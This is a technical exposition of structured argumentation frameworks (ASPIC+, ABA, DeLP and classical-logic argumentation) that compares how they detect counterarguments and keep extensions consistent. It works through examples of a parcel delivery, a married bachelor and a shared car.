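ASPIC+ leaves the ranking of arguments to the user, but Modgil and Prakken describe two standard ways to derive it from rankings of rules and premises. The *last-link* principle compares the last defeasible rules in each argument, while the *weakest-link* principle compares all the uncertain elements.

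The last-link and weakest-link principles give different results for a professor who snores in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave, but it may not deny access to professors. Suppose that the rule about misbehaviour ranks above the rule about professors, and that the rule classifying snoring as misbehaviour ranks below both. It is also less certain that the person snored than that the person is a professor. The last-link principle compares only the two rules about access, so the professor has to leave. The weakest-link principle also takes into account the lower-ranked snoring rule and the less certain premise, so the professor stays. Some writers prefer the first result because they consider the real conflict to be between the two rules about access.

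The intuitive result changes when an example with the same structure is about facts. Someone born in Scotland is presumably Scottish, and Scots presumably like whisky, but fitness lovers presumably don't. With the same rankings, doubt about whether the person is Scottish should weaken the argument that they like whisky, as it does under the weakest-link principle.

The weakest-link principle seems right for the parcel, which is a question of fact, but it doesn't settle the case in which the machine's road report is a day old and the person read the depot's announcement this morning. When both arguments use ordinary premises and defeasible rules, Modgil and Prakken's definition ranks A below B only if A is weaker in both its premises and its rules. If the two rules are equally good, the report's age therefore doesn't rank the machine's argument below the person's. The tie can break if the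 modeller instead writes each fact as a defeasible rule with an empty left-hand side, such as "⇒ p", an alternative Prakken mentions. All the uncertain elements are then rules, and the old report can be the weakest of them, so two encodings that look equivalent can give different winners.

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) applies the three attacks and the preference test, unchanged, to moral choices.

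### Attacks on assumptions

Assumption-based argumentation (ABA), which Bondarenko and colleagues introduced in the 1990s, has only one kind of attack. All its rules are strict, and all the uncertainty lies in *assumptions*, which are formulas an argument may use without support. Each assumption has a contrary, and an argument attacks another if it concludes the contrary of an assumption the other uses. *Relations between assumption-based approaches in nonmonotonic logic and formal argumentation* (2016) notes that ABA defines attacks and extensions directly on assumptions, whereas an ASPIC+ argument is a specific deduction.

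To model the delivery, treat p, q, s and t as facts, and add the assumption g, "the gauge works", to the machine's rule:

- p, q, g → r
- s → ¬r

Let t, the fact that the gauge is faulty, be the contrary of g. Then t attacks A, and A cannot be defended by attacking t, because t rests on no assumption.

The strike produces no attack. A's only assumption is g, whose contrary is t, so B's conclusion ¬r doesn't attack A. B uses no assumption, so A can't attack B either. If the gauge turns out to be fine and the modeller deletes t, every extension contains both arguments, and therefore both the conclusion that the parcel arrives and the conclusion that it doesn't. Only the listed contraries produce attacks here, so concluding the negation of a claim isn't enough to attack it.

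B attacks A only if the modeller adds an assumption for B to attack. For example, the modeller could add "nothing shows that the parcel won't arrive", with ¬r as its contrary, to the machine's rule. B then attacks A, and a matching assumption in the person's rule lets A attack B. Prakken reports that Dung and Thang (2014) generalised this by replacing each defeasible rule with a strict one that has two extra assumptions: that the rule applies, and that nothing shows its conclusion to be false. They proved that, for rule systems without preferences or a separate knowledge base, the translation preserves the conclusions under grounded, preferred and stable semantics.

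The recipe is mechanical, so a program can add the assumptions. It also supports the view of Francesca Toni, one of ABA's developers, that a single kind of attack keeps the theory simple and lets the same software be used for many systems. Prakken replies that it is still unknown whether all of ASPIC+ translates into ABA, and that people do distinguish between rejecting a conclusion and questioning an inference. The second point matters if a program has to tell a person exactly what is in dispute. If the depot is on strike, for example, it would be odd for the program to report this as "You assumed that nothing shows the parcel won't arrive."

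### DeLP: disagreement given the strict knowledge

Defeasible Logic Programming (DeLP) also has strict and defeasible rules, but it tests for conflict differently. In *Defeasible Logic Programming*, García and Simari write Π for a program's facts and strict rules, which together must not yield a contradiction. An argument is a minimal set of defeasible rules that, together with Π, yields its conclusion and no contradiction. Two conclusions *disagree* if adding both to Π produces a contradiction. An argument is a counterargument to another if its conclusion disagrees with the other's final conclusion or an intermediate one.

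For example, one argument may conclude that the van is on the motorway and another that it is in the garage. Neither claim negates the other, but if Π contains the rules that a van on the motorway is moving and that a van in the garage is not, the claims disagree and each argument attacks the other. Parsons and Cohen's *On the relationship between DeLP and ASPIC+* gives a similar abstract case in which ASPIC+ finds no attack because the example lacks the transposed rules. DeLP doesn't transpose rules either, but it finds the conflict by combining both claims with Π and checking whether a contradiction follows. DeLP also allows attacks on a strictly derived conclusion if the argument for it uses a defeasible rule, so Mary could say directly that Bob won't attend both conferences.

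If p, q, s and t are facts and the two rules about the parcel are defeasible, A and B are counterarguments to each other. The faulty gauge is not a counterargument to anything. García and Simari prove that a conclusion which follows from Π alone can neither attack nor be attacked. Making t uncertain wouldn't make it a counterargument either, because t doesn't disagree with p, q or r. The original system has no undercutting defeaters, but Parsons and Cohen describe later extensions of DeLP that label the defeasible rules, so that a rule such as d₃ can attack the label.

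The choice of what goes into Π also matters more than in ASPIC+. If both rules about the parcel are strict, Π is contradictory and DeLP does not allow the program. If only the machine's rule is strict, r follows from Π, and B is no longer an argument. ASPIC+ would build B and then reject it, so a record of the objection would remain. Losing that record is a serious drawback for software meant to explain a disagreement.

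DeLP usually decides which attacks succeed by *specificity*, which prefers arguments that use more information or reach their conclusion more directly, though it can also use priorities between rules. For example, birds usually fly, chickens usually don't, and scared chickens usually do. Tina is a scared chicken, so the argument from the most specific rule wins and DeLP concludes that Tina flies. A counterargument is a *proper defeater* if it ranks above its target and a *blocking defeater* if the two are equal or incomparable. A and B start from unrelated facts, so each blocks the other.

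DeLP then builds a *dialectical tree* with the queried argument at the root, its defeaters below it, their defeaters below them, and so on. Each path down the tree is an argumentation line, in which the two sides take turns. Four constraints apply to each line:

- It must be finite.
- All the arguments on one side must be free of contradiction when combined with one another and with Π.
- No argument may repeat an earlier one or a part of it.
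- Only a proper defeater may answer a blocking defeater.

The second constraint stops a side from winning by contradicting itself. Suppose the person infers the strike from a news report, and the machine replies that the depot is closed for a holiday, so nobody there can be on strike. If Π contains the rule that no parcel arrives when the depot is closed, this reply contradicts the machine's own claim that the parcel arrives today, so it can't appear on the line. The constraint applies only within a line, so two different lines may defend the root with contradictory claims, such as that there was a flood and that there wasn't.

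An argument counts as undefeated if it has no defeaters in the tree or if all of them are defeated; otherwise it is defeated. In A's tree, B is a defeater of A, and A may not appear again to answer B, so A is defeated. B is defeated in its own tree for the same reason, so DeLP's answer to whether the parcel arrives is "undecided". In ASPIC+, a reasoner could choose a side by adopting a preferred extension.

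### Exceptions in classical logic

Classical logic can imitate all this with normality premises, such as the machine's assumption g, which the person attacks with t and t→¬g. But g and t→¬g also imply ¬t, that the gauge is not faulty. The machine can therefore use its assumption that everything is normal to reject the evidence that something is wrong, and the two arguments are deadlocked unless t ranks above g. This doesn't happen with a one-way contrary in ABA or a defeasible rule against a rule's name in ASPIC+, because neither can be used in reverse.

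Prakken shows that rankings don't remove the difficulty entirely. Suppose we observe that Tweety is a penguin. Penguins are abnormal birds with respect to flying, and observations are normally correct. If we assume that Tweety is a normal bird, it follows that Tweety is not a penguin and the observation was wrong. Ranking the assumption about observations above the one about birds gives the sensible answer, but critics call this ad hoc because no general principle supports the ranking. With defeasible rules, we can't build an argument that Tweety is not a penguin.

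The underlying problem is that generalizations with exceptions, unlike classical conditionals, often don't contrapose. Men usually have no beard, but it doesn't follow that people with beards usually aren't men. In statistical terms, a high probability of Q given P does not imply a high probability of not-P given not-Q.

Still, the classical version needs only one kind of inference, and backward reasoning is sometimes useful. If a van runs out of fuel while its gauge reads full, one should suspect the gauge. A system whose defeasible rules apply only from premises to conclusion needs a separate rule to draw that inference. Logicians agree that such rules do not contrapose strictly, but disagree about whether they should contrapose defeasibly.

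### Who has to foresee the exception

In each system, the faulty gauge becomes a counterargument only if someone has prepared for it:

| System | What must be in place | Who must have thought of faulty gauges |
|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | g in the machine's rule, and t→¬g | the authors of both bases |
| ABA | g in the machine's rule, with t as its contrary | whoever writes the rule and its contraries |
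| ASPIC+ | the name d₁, and t ⇒ ¬d₁ | the author of the person's base |
| DeLP with labels | a label for the machine's rule, and a rule against it | the author of the person's base |

Naming rules is the best way to divide the work of writing rules and their exceptions. The machine's author names the rule once, and other people can add exceptions for flat tyres and lost drivers later. A classical catch-all assumption, "this rule applies", divides the work in the same way but also allows the backward arguments. However, the person's base must refer to the machine's rule by name, so the machine must first disclose that it has such a rule.

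General rules reduce the work. Prakken models the philosopher Douglas Walton's *argument schemes*, common patterns of non-deductive reasoning, as defeasible rules. One scheme goes from "this person is in a position to know" and "this person says so" to "it is so". Walton attaches critical questions to each scheme. Here, the question of whether the person really said it points to an undermining attack, and the question of whether the person is honest points to an undercutting defeater. A scheme for instruments could go from "the gauge reads full" to "the tank is full", with one exception for faulty instruments. Rule names can contain variables, so a fault in one van's gauge blocks the inference only for that van.

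Two agents may also not know which rules the other has. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, represent this uncertainty as a set of possible argument graphs. If the machine doesn't know whether the person believes t, each possible graph contains both the premise t and the argument T that uses it, or neither. A method that treats each argument as separately uncertain would wrongly allow T without its premise. They prove that such methods can't represent everything that uncertain ASPIC+ rules and premises can, and that uncertainty about rules can produce sets of graphs that uncertainty about premises can't. To predict objections, an agent therefore has to track the other side's possible rules as well as its possible beliefs.

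A person may also remain unconvinced without having a suitable rule. Under the grounded, preferred and stable semantics, an argument that nobody attacks belongs to every extension. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (Müller, Vesic and Yun, 2026) drops this requirement. In its example, somebody argues that a violin is a Stradivarius because Alex says so. A listener who doubts that Alex said it may reject the argument without a counterargument, unless another argument supports the premise. In its framework, any step from premises to a different conclusion can have a name, and rules aren't divided into strict and defeasible. An argument can also contain an objection without attacking with it. If the person argues "a full reading proves nothing here, so I'll ring the depot", the objection to A is a premise and the claim is about a phone call, so the argument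 doesn't attack A.

The person waiting for the parcel might also doubt that the road is open without believing that it is closed. A program that looks only for counterarguments would miss this disagreement, because nothing in the person's base conflicts with the machine's premise.

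## The consistency test: when a definition lets contradictory arguments stand together

A program that finds counterarguments correctly can still make mistakes when it decides which arguments to accept. Dung's conflict-free condition ensures only that no accepted argument attacks another, so if the definition of attack misses a conflict, an extension can contain arguments that contradict one another.

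*On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* (Caminada and Amgoud, 2007) showed that several well-known rule-based systems let contradictory arguments stand together. It proposed conditions, called *rationality postulates*, that every such system should satisfy.

### The married bachelor

The main example concerns John, who wears something that looks like a wedding ring and often goes out late with friends. Under one defeasible rule, someone who wears such a ring is married, and under another, someone who often goes out late is a bachelor. Under two strict rules, a married man has a wife and a bachelor has none.

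From this a program can build an argument that John has a wife and an argument that he doesn't. In the system that Caminada and Amgoud examined, an early version of ASPIC+, these two arguments attack each other. Nothing attacks the arguments for "John is married" and "John is a bachelor", because neither statement is the negation of the other. The grounded extension therefore contains the arguments for both statements, but neither argument about the wife. A user who then applies the two strict rules by hand will conclude that John both has a wife and doesn't.

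The postulates exclude this:

- *Direct consistency*: the conclusions of an extension never include both a formula and its negation.
- *Closure*: if the conclusions of an extension include everything on the left of a strict rule, they also include what is on the right.
- *Indirect consistency*: applying the strict rules to an extension's conclusions never yields both a formula and its negation.

The grounded extension in John's case satisfies direct consistency but violates closure and indirect consistency. Caminada and Amgoud prove that closure and direct consistency together guarantee indirect consistency. They also prove that if every extension satisfies the postulates, so do the conclusions shared by all the extensions.

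Some designers had already tried to prevent such results by widening the definition of attack. In a 1997 system by Prakken and Sartor, two arguments conflict if strict rules can extend them to opposite conclusions. This definition detects the married bachelor conflict, but not cases where two defeasible conclusions contradict a known fact only when combined. DeLP detects those cases too, because it checks whether two conclusions contradict each other given all the strict knowledge.

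Caminada and Amgoud then give a case where DeLP fails. In an everyday version, Ann will presumably come to dinner, and if she does, her partner presumably will too. The same goes for Bob and his partner. There are only three chairs, and a strict rule excludes seating four people on them. DeLP compares conclusions two at a time, and any two guests fit, so no argument has a counterargument and DeLP accepts that all four guests will come.

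Caminada and Amgoud's own repair has two parts, both now in ASPIC+. The first closes the strict rules under transposition, so "a married man has a wife" also yields "a man without a wife is not married". The argument that John has no wife can then continue to the conclusion that he is not married, so the arguments about marriage now have attackers. Transposition is enough for the grounded extension to satisfy the postulates, but not for preferred extensions.

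Caminada (2017), in *Rationality Postulates*, shows how contradictory arguments can stand together using the example of three friends, John, Mary and Suzy, who all want to ride a tandem with two seats. The argument that John and Mary ride, so Suzy doesn't, attacks the argument that Suzy rides because she wants to. John's and Mary's arguments for riding are attacked in the same way. If each friend's argument can attack its attacker in return, the three arguments defend themselves, and one preferred extension includes the conclusion that all three friends ride the tandem.

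The second part of the repair removes this extension by forbidding attacks on the conclusion of a strict rule. "Suzy doesn't ride" is such a conclusion, so Suzy's argument can't attack back, and every preferred extension has exactly two riders. The same restriction stopped Mary, in the conference example, from simply denying that Bob would attend both meetings. The restriction is useful because the rival system that permits such denials satisfies the postulates only under grounded semantics, and it needs a ranking that compares every defeasible rule with every other.

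### A contradiction that no two arguments contain

The tandem problem does not depend on defeasible rules. It also arises in classical logic if arguments attack each other exactly when their supports are jointly inconsistent, the definition that Vasileiou and colleagues use between two agents. Take the pooled base

{a, b, ¬a∨¬b}

where a means that Ann has the car today and b that Bob has it. The third formula means that they don't both have it. Let E be the set of all arguments whose support contains at most one of these formulas.

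1. Any two of the three formulas are consistent together, so no two arguments in E attack each other. E is conflict-free.
2. Every argument outside E has exactly two formulas in its support, because a support must be consistent and all three formulas together are not.
3. The remaining formula is inconsistent with those two. It supports an argument in E, which therefore attacks the argument outside.
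4. E is conflict-free and attacks everything outside it, so E is a stable extension, and therefore also a preferred one.

Yet the premises of E are a, b and ¬a∨¬b. A reasoner who adopts E accepts that Ann has the car, that Bob has it, and that they don't both have it. The graph also has three consistent stable extensions, one for each pair of formulas, but nothing in the graph shows that E, unlike them, is inconsistent.

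Amgoud and Besnard (2013), in *Logical limits of abstract argumentation frameworks*, prove that this failure is general. Suppose attacks are always mutual and occur only between arguments with jointly inconsistent supports. If the base has a minimal inconsistent set with more than two members, some admissible set of arguments has contradictory conclusions. The proof divides the minimal inconsistent set into three non-empty parts and takes an argument from each. Any two parts leave out some member of the set, so they are consistent together and their arguments don't attack each other. Since all attacks are mutual, a conflict-free set attacks all its attackers and is therefore admissible.

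The result is awkward because inconsistency has no direction. If a set of formulas is inconsistent, each part conflicts with the rest, so mutual attacks seem the natural way to represent it. Amgoud and Besnard draw this conclusion themselves, but then show that one can't use mutual attacks.

The delivery example has a minimal inconsistent set with five members, {p, q, p∧q→r, s, s→¬r}, so the theorem applies to it. Two arguments conflict only if their supports together contain all five. One stable extension therefore consists of every argument that uses at most two of them. It contains B, the argument from the strike that the parcel does not arrive today, and excludes A, which uses three and which B attacks. But it also contains ⟨{p, q}, p∧q⟩, which concludes that the road is open and the gauge reads full, and the argument whose only premise is the machine's rule p∧q→r. A program that reported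 this extension would give the person conclusions that can't all be true: the road is open, the gauge reads full, the parcel arrives today if both are true, and the parcel doesn't arrive today. Restricting each agent to arguments from its own base doesn't help, since these arguments all come from one base or the other.

Joint inconsistency is still a reasonable way to find a disagreement, since it detects the conflict between A and B. It causes problems when a program treats these conflicts as arrows in one of Dung's graphs and uses the graph to determine which arguments to accept.

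### Which attacks pass

In *Instantiating abstract argumentation with classical logic arguments*, Gorogiannis and Hunter (2011) combined each attack relation used for classical logic with the different kinds of extension and checked the results against a list of postulates. One postulate requires the premises of all the arguments in an extension to be consistent together. This is stricter than direct consistency, which concerns only the conclusions.

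*Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* shows that rebuttal fails the consistency test, using the base {a∧b, ¬a∧c}. One argument uses the first formula to conclude b, and another uses the second to conclude c. Their premises contradict each other over a, but nothing in the base supports ¬b or ¬c, so neither argument has a rebuttal and both belong to every extension.

This outcome is not obviously wrong. Suppose one witness says that a van was red and speeding, and another says that it was not speeding and had a broken headlight. Many people would conclude that the van was red and had a broken headlight, and would leave open whether it was speeding. The two statements can't both be true as they stand, so the postulate forbids this conclusion unless the modeller splits each statement into two formulas.

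But rebuttal has worse failures. With the base {x, y, x→¬y}, Amgoud and Besnard find an admissible set of arguments whose claims are ¬x, ¬y and x∧y. x∧y contradicts ¬x but is not equivalent to x, so the arguments for these two claims don't rebut each other.

Direct undercut, in which the attacker denies a single premise, passes the consistency test. For the base about Ann, Bob and the car, it gives three preferred extensions, each using exactly two of the three formulas. The contradictory set E is no longer admissible. If Bob has the car and they don't both have it, then Ann doesn't have it, and this argument attacks the argument from a. No argument in E can attack back, because no single formula refutes another.

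In *Tuning Logical Argumentation Frameworks*, Arieli, Borg and Straßer (2020) give a short proof that this works for any admissible set that contains every argument it defends. Grounded, preferred and stable extensions are all such sets.

1. Suppose that the premises used in such an extension are inconsistent. Some of them, φ₁, …, φₙ, then form a minimal inconsistent set.
2. All of these except φₙ together entail ¬φₙ. This gives a new argument, C, which attacks whichever accepted argument uses φₙ.
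3. Any attacker of C denies a single premise φᵢ. Some accepted argument uses φᵢ too, so the attacker also attacks that argument, and the extension must attack the attacker.
4. The extension therefore defends C and must contain it. But C attacks an accepted argument, so the extension isn't conflict-free, which is a contradiction.

Step 3 fails for attacks that deny several premises together. An argument can attack "Ann has the car and Bob has it" without attacking either "Ann has it" or "Bob has it" separately. Arieli and colleagues show that E is again a stable extension if the attacks are undercuts or defeaters in general. The same is true for canonical undercuts alone. For example, a implies that Ann has the car or Bob doesn't, which is equivalent to denying b∧(¬a∨¬b).

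| Attack relation | Premises of the grounded extension | Premises of preferred and stable extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint inconsistency | always consistent | can be inconsistent |
| Rebuttal | can be inconsistent | can be inconsistent |
| Defeater, undercut, canonical undercut | always consistent | can be inconsistent |
| Direct undercut | always consistent | always consistent |

Except with rebuttal, the grounded extension is consistent because it contains only arguments built entirely from free formulas (those in no minimal inconsistent set). These arguments neither attack others nor have attackers, while any argument that uses a formula from a minimal inconsistent set has an attacker. In the delivery example, the grounded extension therefore keeps the faulty gauge but nothing about the parcel.

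The table shows that anyone who puts canonical undercuts into a Dung graph should expect contradictory extensions. Besnard and Hunter recommend canonical undercuts as representatives of all the others, but they examine arguments in trees and don't collect them into extensions, so this result doesn't refute their own theory.

Direct undercuts guarantee consistency, but with two agents they may require arguments that neither agent holds. In the delivery example, every direct undercut of A combines the machine's premises with the person's. If the agents refuse to mix premises, neither can build a direct undercut against the other here, and A and B are both accepted.

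### Preferences can undo the guarantee

Direct undercut passes the consistency test only if no attacks are deleted. In *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, Amgoud and Vesic take the base {x, ¬y, x→y} and suppose that x is more certain than the other two formulas. The argument from ¬y and x→y to ¬x attacks the argument for x. Amgoud and Cayrol's method ignores an attack if its target ranks higher than the attacker, so it removes this one. The resulting graph has a stable extension that contains the arguments for both x and ¬x.

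The preference was meant to decide the conflict in favour of x. Deleting the arrow instead removes the only record of the conflict, so the two arguments can be accepted together. Amgoud and Vesic propose keeping all the attacks and using preferences later, to compare whole sets of arguments. Modgil and Prakken (2018) still let a preference make an attack fail, but revise the definition of a conflict-free set so that, in ASPIC+, no such set contains both an argument and its attacker, even if the attack fails as a defeat. Either change excludes the extension that contains both x and ¬x.

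### Keeping the definition and changing something else

The tutorial on deductive arguments suggests that a check outside the graph, rather than the definition of attack, could determine whether the accepted premises are consistent. García and Simari already do part of this in DeLP, whose dialectical trees exclude a line of argument in which one side contradicts itself.

Such a check is easy to add and may be enough for a program that explains one disagreement to one person. But it only shows that an extension is contradictory. If E fails the check, someone still has to decide whether to give up Ann's having the car, Bob's having it, or the rule, and the graph doesn't show which. Caminada also objects that Dung's approach is meant to select arguments by their place in the graph, without looking inside them.

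Another option is to let sets of arguments attack jointly. Amgoud and Besnard attribute the failure partly to the fact that each attack in Dung's graphs links only two arguments. A *collective attack* runs from a set of arguments to a single argument and takes effect only if the whole set is accepted. Ho and Schlobach (2025) use collective attacks for conflicts among three or more formulas. In the car example, the arguments from a and b together attack the argument from ¬a∨¬b, and each of the other two pairs attacks the remaining argument. E is then not conflict-free, and the stable extensions are the three sensible ones.

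Collective attacks suit a dispute between two agents rather well. In the delivery example, five arguments with one premise each and five collective attacks represent the whole conflict, with any four of the arguments together attacking the fifth. Ordinary attacks require arguments that combine premises, and Amgoud and Besnard's results imply that each of the 30 non-empty proper subsets of the five formulas supports some argument. With collective attacks, neither agent has to put forward an argument that uses the other's premises. However, methods designed for ordinary graphs no longer apply directly.

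Arieli and colleagues prove the consistency guarantee for direct attacks without requiring supports to be consistent or minimal, as the classical definition of an argument does. Their result also covers many logics besides classical logic. A program can therefore skip these two computationally demanding checks on every argument and still obtain consistent extensions.

But dropping the consistency requirement can let a contradiction undermine an unrelated argument. Caminada describes a version of this problem for rule-based systems. John says that a cup of coffee contains sugar, Mary says that it doesn't, and a forecaster predicts rain. In classical logic, the two statements about sugar together entail everything, including that it won't rain. The resulting argument attacks the forecast, so the grounded extension no longer includes the forecast. Forbidding rules with contradictory premises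 doesn't solve this, because the same conclusion can be reached in two steps. "There is sugar" entails "there is sugar or it won't rain", which together with "there is no sugar" entails "it won't rain".

When supports are explicit sets of formulas, the remedy is Arieli and colleagues' rule that an argument without premises can attack one with contradictory premises. Nothing can attack an argument without premises, so the grounded extension always contains it, and arguments from unrelated formulas remain acceptable.

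For rule-based systems, Dung and Thang (2014), in *Closure and Consistency In Logic-Associated Argumentation*, propose a condition weaker than transposition, the *self-contradiction axiom*. It requires, roughly, that if some statements lead to a contradiction, they also lead to a denial of the statements themselves. The original rules about John violate it, because "married" and "bachelor" lead to contradictory conclusions about a wife but not to "not married" or "not a bachelor". The axiom guarantees consistency in both assumption-based systems and systems like ASPIC+ without preferences, and it doesn't make unrelated topics interfere with one another. In their example of such interference, no conclusion about the colour of a Thai person's hair can be drawn until the question of whether penguins fly is settled.

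### Do the arguments add anything?

A *maximal consistent subset* of a base is a consistent subset that becomes inconsistent if any other formula from the base is added. In 1970 Rescher and Manor proposed a simple way to reason from an inconsistent base without using arguments or attacks: find all its maximal consistent subsets and accept whatever follows from every one of them.

Amgoud and Besnard prove that if attacks occur only between arguments with jointly inconsistent supports and the system satisfies the postulates, each stable extension contains exactly the arguments built from some maximal consistent subset of the base. With direct undercut, there is one stable extension for every such subset, and the preferred extensions are the same as the stable ones. Other attack relations may select only some of the subsets, but Amgoud and Besnard regard such a selection as arbitrary because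 nothing in the base justifies it. They also argue that the extensions are the largest conflict-free sets, which would make the notion of defence "useless". The car example shows that this is wrong for direct undercut, since E is conflict-free there and fails only because it doesn't defend its members.

In the delivery example, the pooled base has five maximal consistent subsets, each of which leaves out one of the five conflicting formulas. The subsets without p, q or the machine's rule imply that the parcel does not arrive today, while those without s or the person's rule imply that it does. All five agree on little beyond t and a few weak claims, such as "the road is open or the gauge reads full".

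Counting the subsets wouldn't settle the matter either, because the count depends on how the premises are written. Three subsets are against an arrival and two are for it, but if the machine's author had written its three premises as one conjunction, there would be one against and two for.

For classical logic without preferences, I don't see a way around this result as far as conclusions are concerned.

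The arguments still show who can answer whom and with which reasons. Caminada and Amgoud point out that argumentation has proof procedures close to the way people discuss an issue. For example, "the depot is on strike, so it won't come" is more useful to someone waiting for a parcel than a list of five subsets.

Modgil and Prakken aim to counter critiques of Dung's framework like this one, and they also argue that defeasible rules show how general ASPIC+ is. Those rules matter here because they allow undercutting defeaters, which violate the assumption in Amgoud and Besnard's theorems that every attack comes from an inconsistency between supports. In ASPIC+, the argument that the gauge is faulty attacks A, although it is consistent with all of A's premises. This defends B, so every extension supports the conclusion that the parcel won't arrive today. The maximal consistent subsets don't yield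 this conclusion, because t belongs to all of them and doesn't change what any of them implies about the parcel.

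## D'Agostino and Modgil: arguing from the other side's premises

Direct undercuts keep extensions consistent only if an argument can combine formulas from anywhere in the base. If the machine and the person each argue only from their own knowledge base, neither can directly undercut the other. Every extension then contains both A and B, so the accepted premises are inconsistent.

If the person may use the machine's formulas q and p∧q→r, the person can argue that the road is closed, which directly undercuts A. The consistency proof for direct undercuts depends on such arguments, because it uses all but one of the formulas in a minimal inconsistent set to argue against the remaining one. If the set contains formulas from two agents, this argument uses formulas from both, unless the remaining formula is the only one its owner contributed.

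In that exceptional case, the same formulas can lead to different outcomes depending on who holds them, as the car example shows. One agent holds {a, b}, that Ann has the car today and that Bob has it, and the other holds {¬a∨¬b}, that they don't both have it. The first agent can refute the second's formula, but the second can't refute a or b individually, so every extension accepts that both have the car. If b belonged to the second agent instead, that agent could refute a and would win. If three agents held one formula each, nobody could attack anybody, and all three formulas would be accepted.

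### Answering from one's own knowledge

Aubry and Risch (2005), in *Toward a Logical Tool for Generating New Arguments*, let two agents with separate, consistent bases answer each other without borrowing. An agent is *for* a set of formulas if its base entails them, *against* the set if its base contradicts it, and otherwise *neutral*. (An agent can also have constraints beyond consistency, and is *puzzled* if these stop it from accepting either a formula or its negation.)

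The person waiting for the parcel is neutral about each of the machine's three premises but against the three together, so there is a conflict but no direct undercut. Aubry and Risch observe that agents tend to turn against a set of formulas as it grows, so a speaker who wants to avoid conflict should keep arguments small.

To answer an argument, an agent searches its own base for the minimal subsets inconsistent with the argument's support. Aubry and Risch prove that these subsets are the supports of the canonical undercuts the agent can build. The person finds {s, s→¬r} and replies that the machine's premises are not all true. An agent that is neutral about the whole support has no reply.

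This method finds the disagreement, but it does not determine which arguments to accept. If we use the replies as arrows in one of Dung's graphs, an extension can be contradictory even though neither side has borrowed the other's premises. The same is true of canonical undercuts in general.

### The foreign commitment problem

Borrowing restores consistency but creates a difficulty in a dialogue, because someone who uses a premise normally commits to it and may have to defend it. D'Agostino and Modgil discuss this as the *foreign commitment problem* in *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic* (2018).

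Suppose one agent says that Ann has the car. A second replies that Bob has it and they don't both have it, so Ann doesn't. If attacks may target only premises, the first agent can't just repeat that Ann has the car, because that contradicts only the reply's conclusion. To attack either premise of the reply, it must combine its own claim with the other premise. For example, it can argue that Bob doesn't have the car because Ann has it and they don't both have it. The first agent therefore has to assert something that only its opponent believes. A third agent might then challenge that premise, and the first agent would have to defend the opponent's view.

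Allowing attacks on conclusions would let the first agent insist, but the arguments for a, b and ¬a∨¬b would then defend one another. This would produce a contradictory extension, as in the example of the three friends on the tandem.

### Supposing a premise without asserting it

People often use an opponent's premise without committing to it by saying "suppose you're right about that". D'Agostino and Modgil build this into the definition of an argument. A *dialectical argument* is a triple ⟨Δ, Γ, α⟩. The set Δ contains the *commitments*, which are premises the speaker accepts as true. The set Γ contains the *suppositions*, which are premises the speaker assumes for the sake of argument. The two sets share no members, and together they entail the claim α. They need not be consistent or minimal.

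The claim can also be ⊥, which stands for a contradiction. One argument attacks another in either of two cases:

- its claim denies one of the other argument's commitments;
- its claim is ⊥, and at least one of its suppositions is a commitment of the other argument.

Nobody can attack a supposition, because nobody has asserted it. The delivery example now yields these arguments, among others:

| Commitments | Suppositions | Claim | In words |
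|---|---|---|---|
| s, s→¬r | q, p∧q→r | ¬p | Given the strike, and supposing you're right about the gauge and your rule, the road isn't open. |
| s, s→¬r | p, q, p∧q→r | ⊥ | Given the strike, your premises can't all be true. |
| p, q, p∧q→r | s, s→¬r | ⊥ | Given the road, the gauge and my rule, yours can't all be true either. |
| none | all five | ⊥ | These five can't all be true. |

The person can use either of the first two arguments against A without asserting anything about the road or the gauge, and the machine can answer with the third. In the car example, the agent who holds only ¬a∨¬b can now say that, supposing Ann has the car, Bob doesn't. Both sides can attack no matter how the formulas are distributed between them.

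An attack succeeds as a *defeat* unless the attacker ranks strictly below the premise it targets. The one exception is an argument for ⊥ with no commitments, whose attacks always succeed because no ranking can justify accepting a contradiction.

What a speaker may suppose depends on whether they are challenging or defending a set of arguments. A challenger may suppose any commitment in the set or in the argument under attack, while a defender may suppose only the commitments of the challenging argument. The rules differ because the defender has to maintain the whole set, while the challenger needs only one objection that the defender can't answer from the set. Extensions then work as in Dung's theory, with defeats in place of attacks.

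An extension's conclusions include only the claims of its arguments that have no suppositions. The person can therefore use the first argument in the table without coming to believe that the road is closed. Under ordinary borrowing, the same argument would count as a reason to believe it.

The faulty gauge is still not a counterargument, because supposing all the machine's premises and adding t leads to no contradiction. D'Agostino and Modgil have also applied the distinction between commitments and suppositions to ASPIC+, where a defeasible rule can express the missing exception.

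### Exposing a contradiction

The last argument in the table has no commitments, so nothing can attack it. Anyone can use it against a set of arguments that relies on all five formulas, whatever they believe about roads or strikes.

D'Agostino and Modgil compare this to Socrates' way of questioning people and to a passage in Galileo. Galileo's spokesman refutes Aristotle's theory that heavier bodies fall faster, using only what its defender accepts. He supposes that the theory is true and imagines tying a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair is heavier than either stone and so should fall faster than both.

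No admissible set can contain arguments whose commitments together include all five formulas, because the argument with no commitments would defeat some of those arguments and the set could not defend them against it. The second argument in the table is logically the same as the person's canonical undercut, since deriving a contradiction from some premises is the same as showing that they are not all true. But a challenger may also gather premises from several arguments and suppose them together, and this rules out the contradictory extension that canonical undercuts allow.

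The definitions still start from a single base and don't specify which agent holds which formula. To represent two agents, one could require each argument's commitments to come from one agent's base. The consistency result would still hold, because its proof needs only the argument with no commitments. But many of the other theorems wouldn't automatically hold, because they assume that every premise of an argument can serve as either a commitment or a supposition.

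### Dropping the checks on each argument

In Besnard and Hunter's theory, a program must check that an argument's support is consistent before admitting the argument. D'Agostino and Modgil allow an argument with contradictory commitments into the graph, because an argument with no commitments will defeat it. If somebody uses the contradictory statements about sugar in the coffee to attack the weather forecast, one can defeat the attack by supposing both statements and deriving ⊥, so the forecast stands. Arieli and colleagues get much the same result with arguments that have no premises.

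The minimality check is harder to replace because an unnecessary premise can change an argument's rank. Suppose an argument ranks below a premise only if all its own premises are less certain than that premise. An agent with a doubtful argument could then add an irrelevant certainty, such as "Paris is in France", and the argument would no longer rank below the premise it targets.

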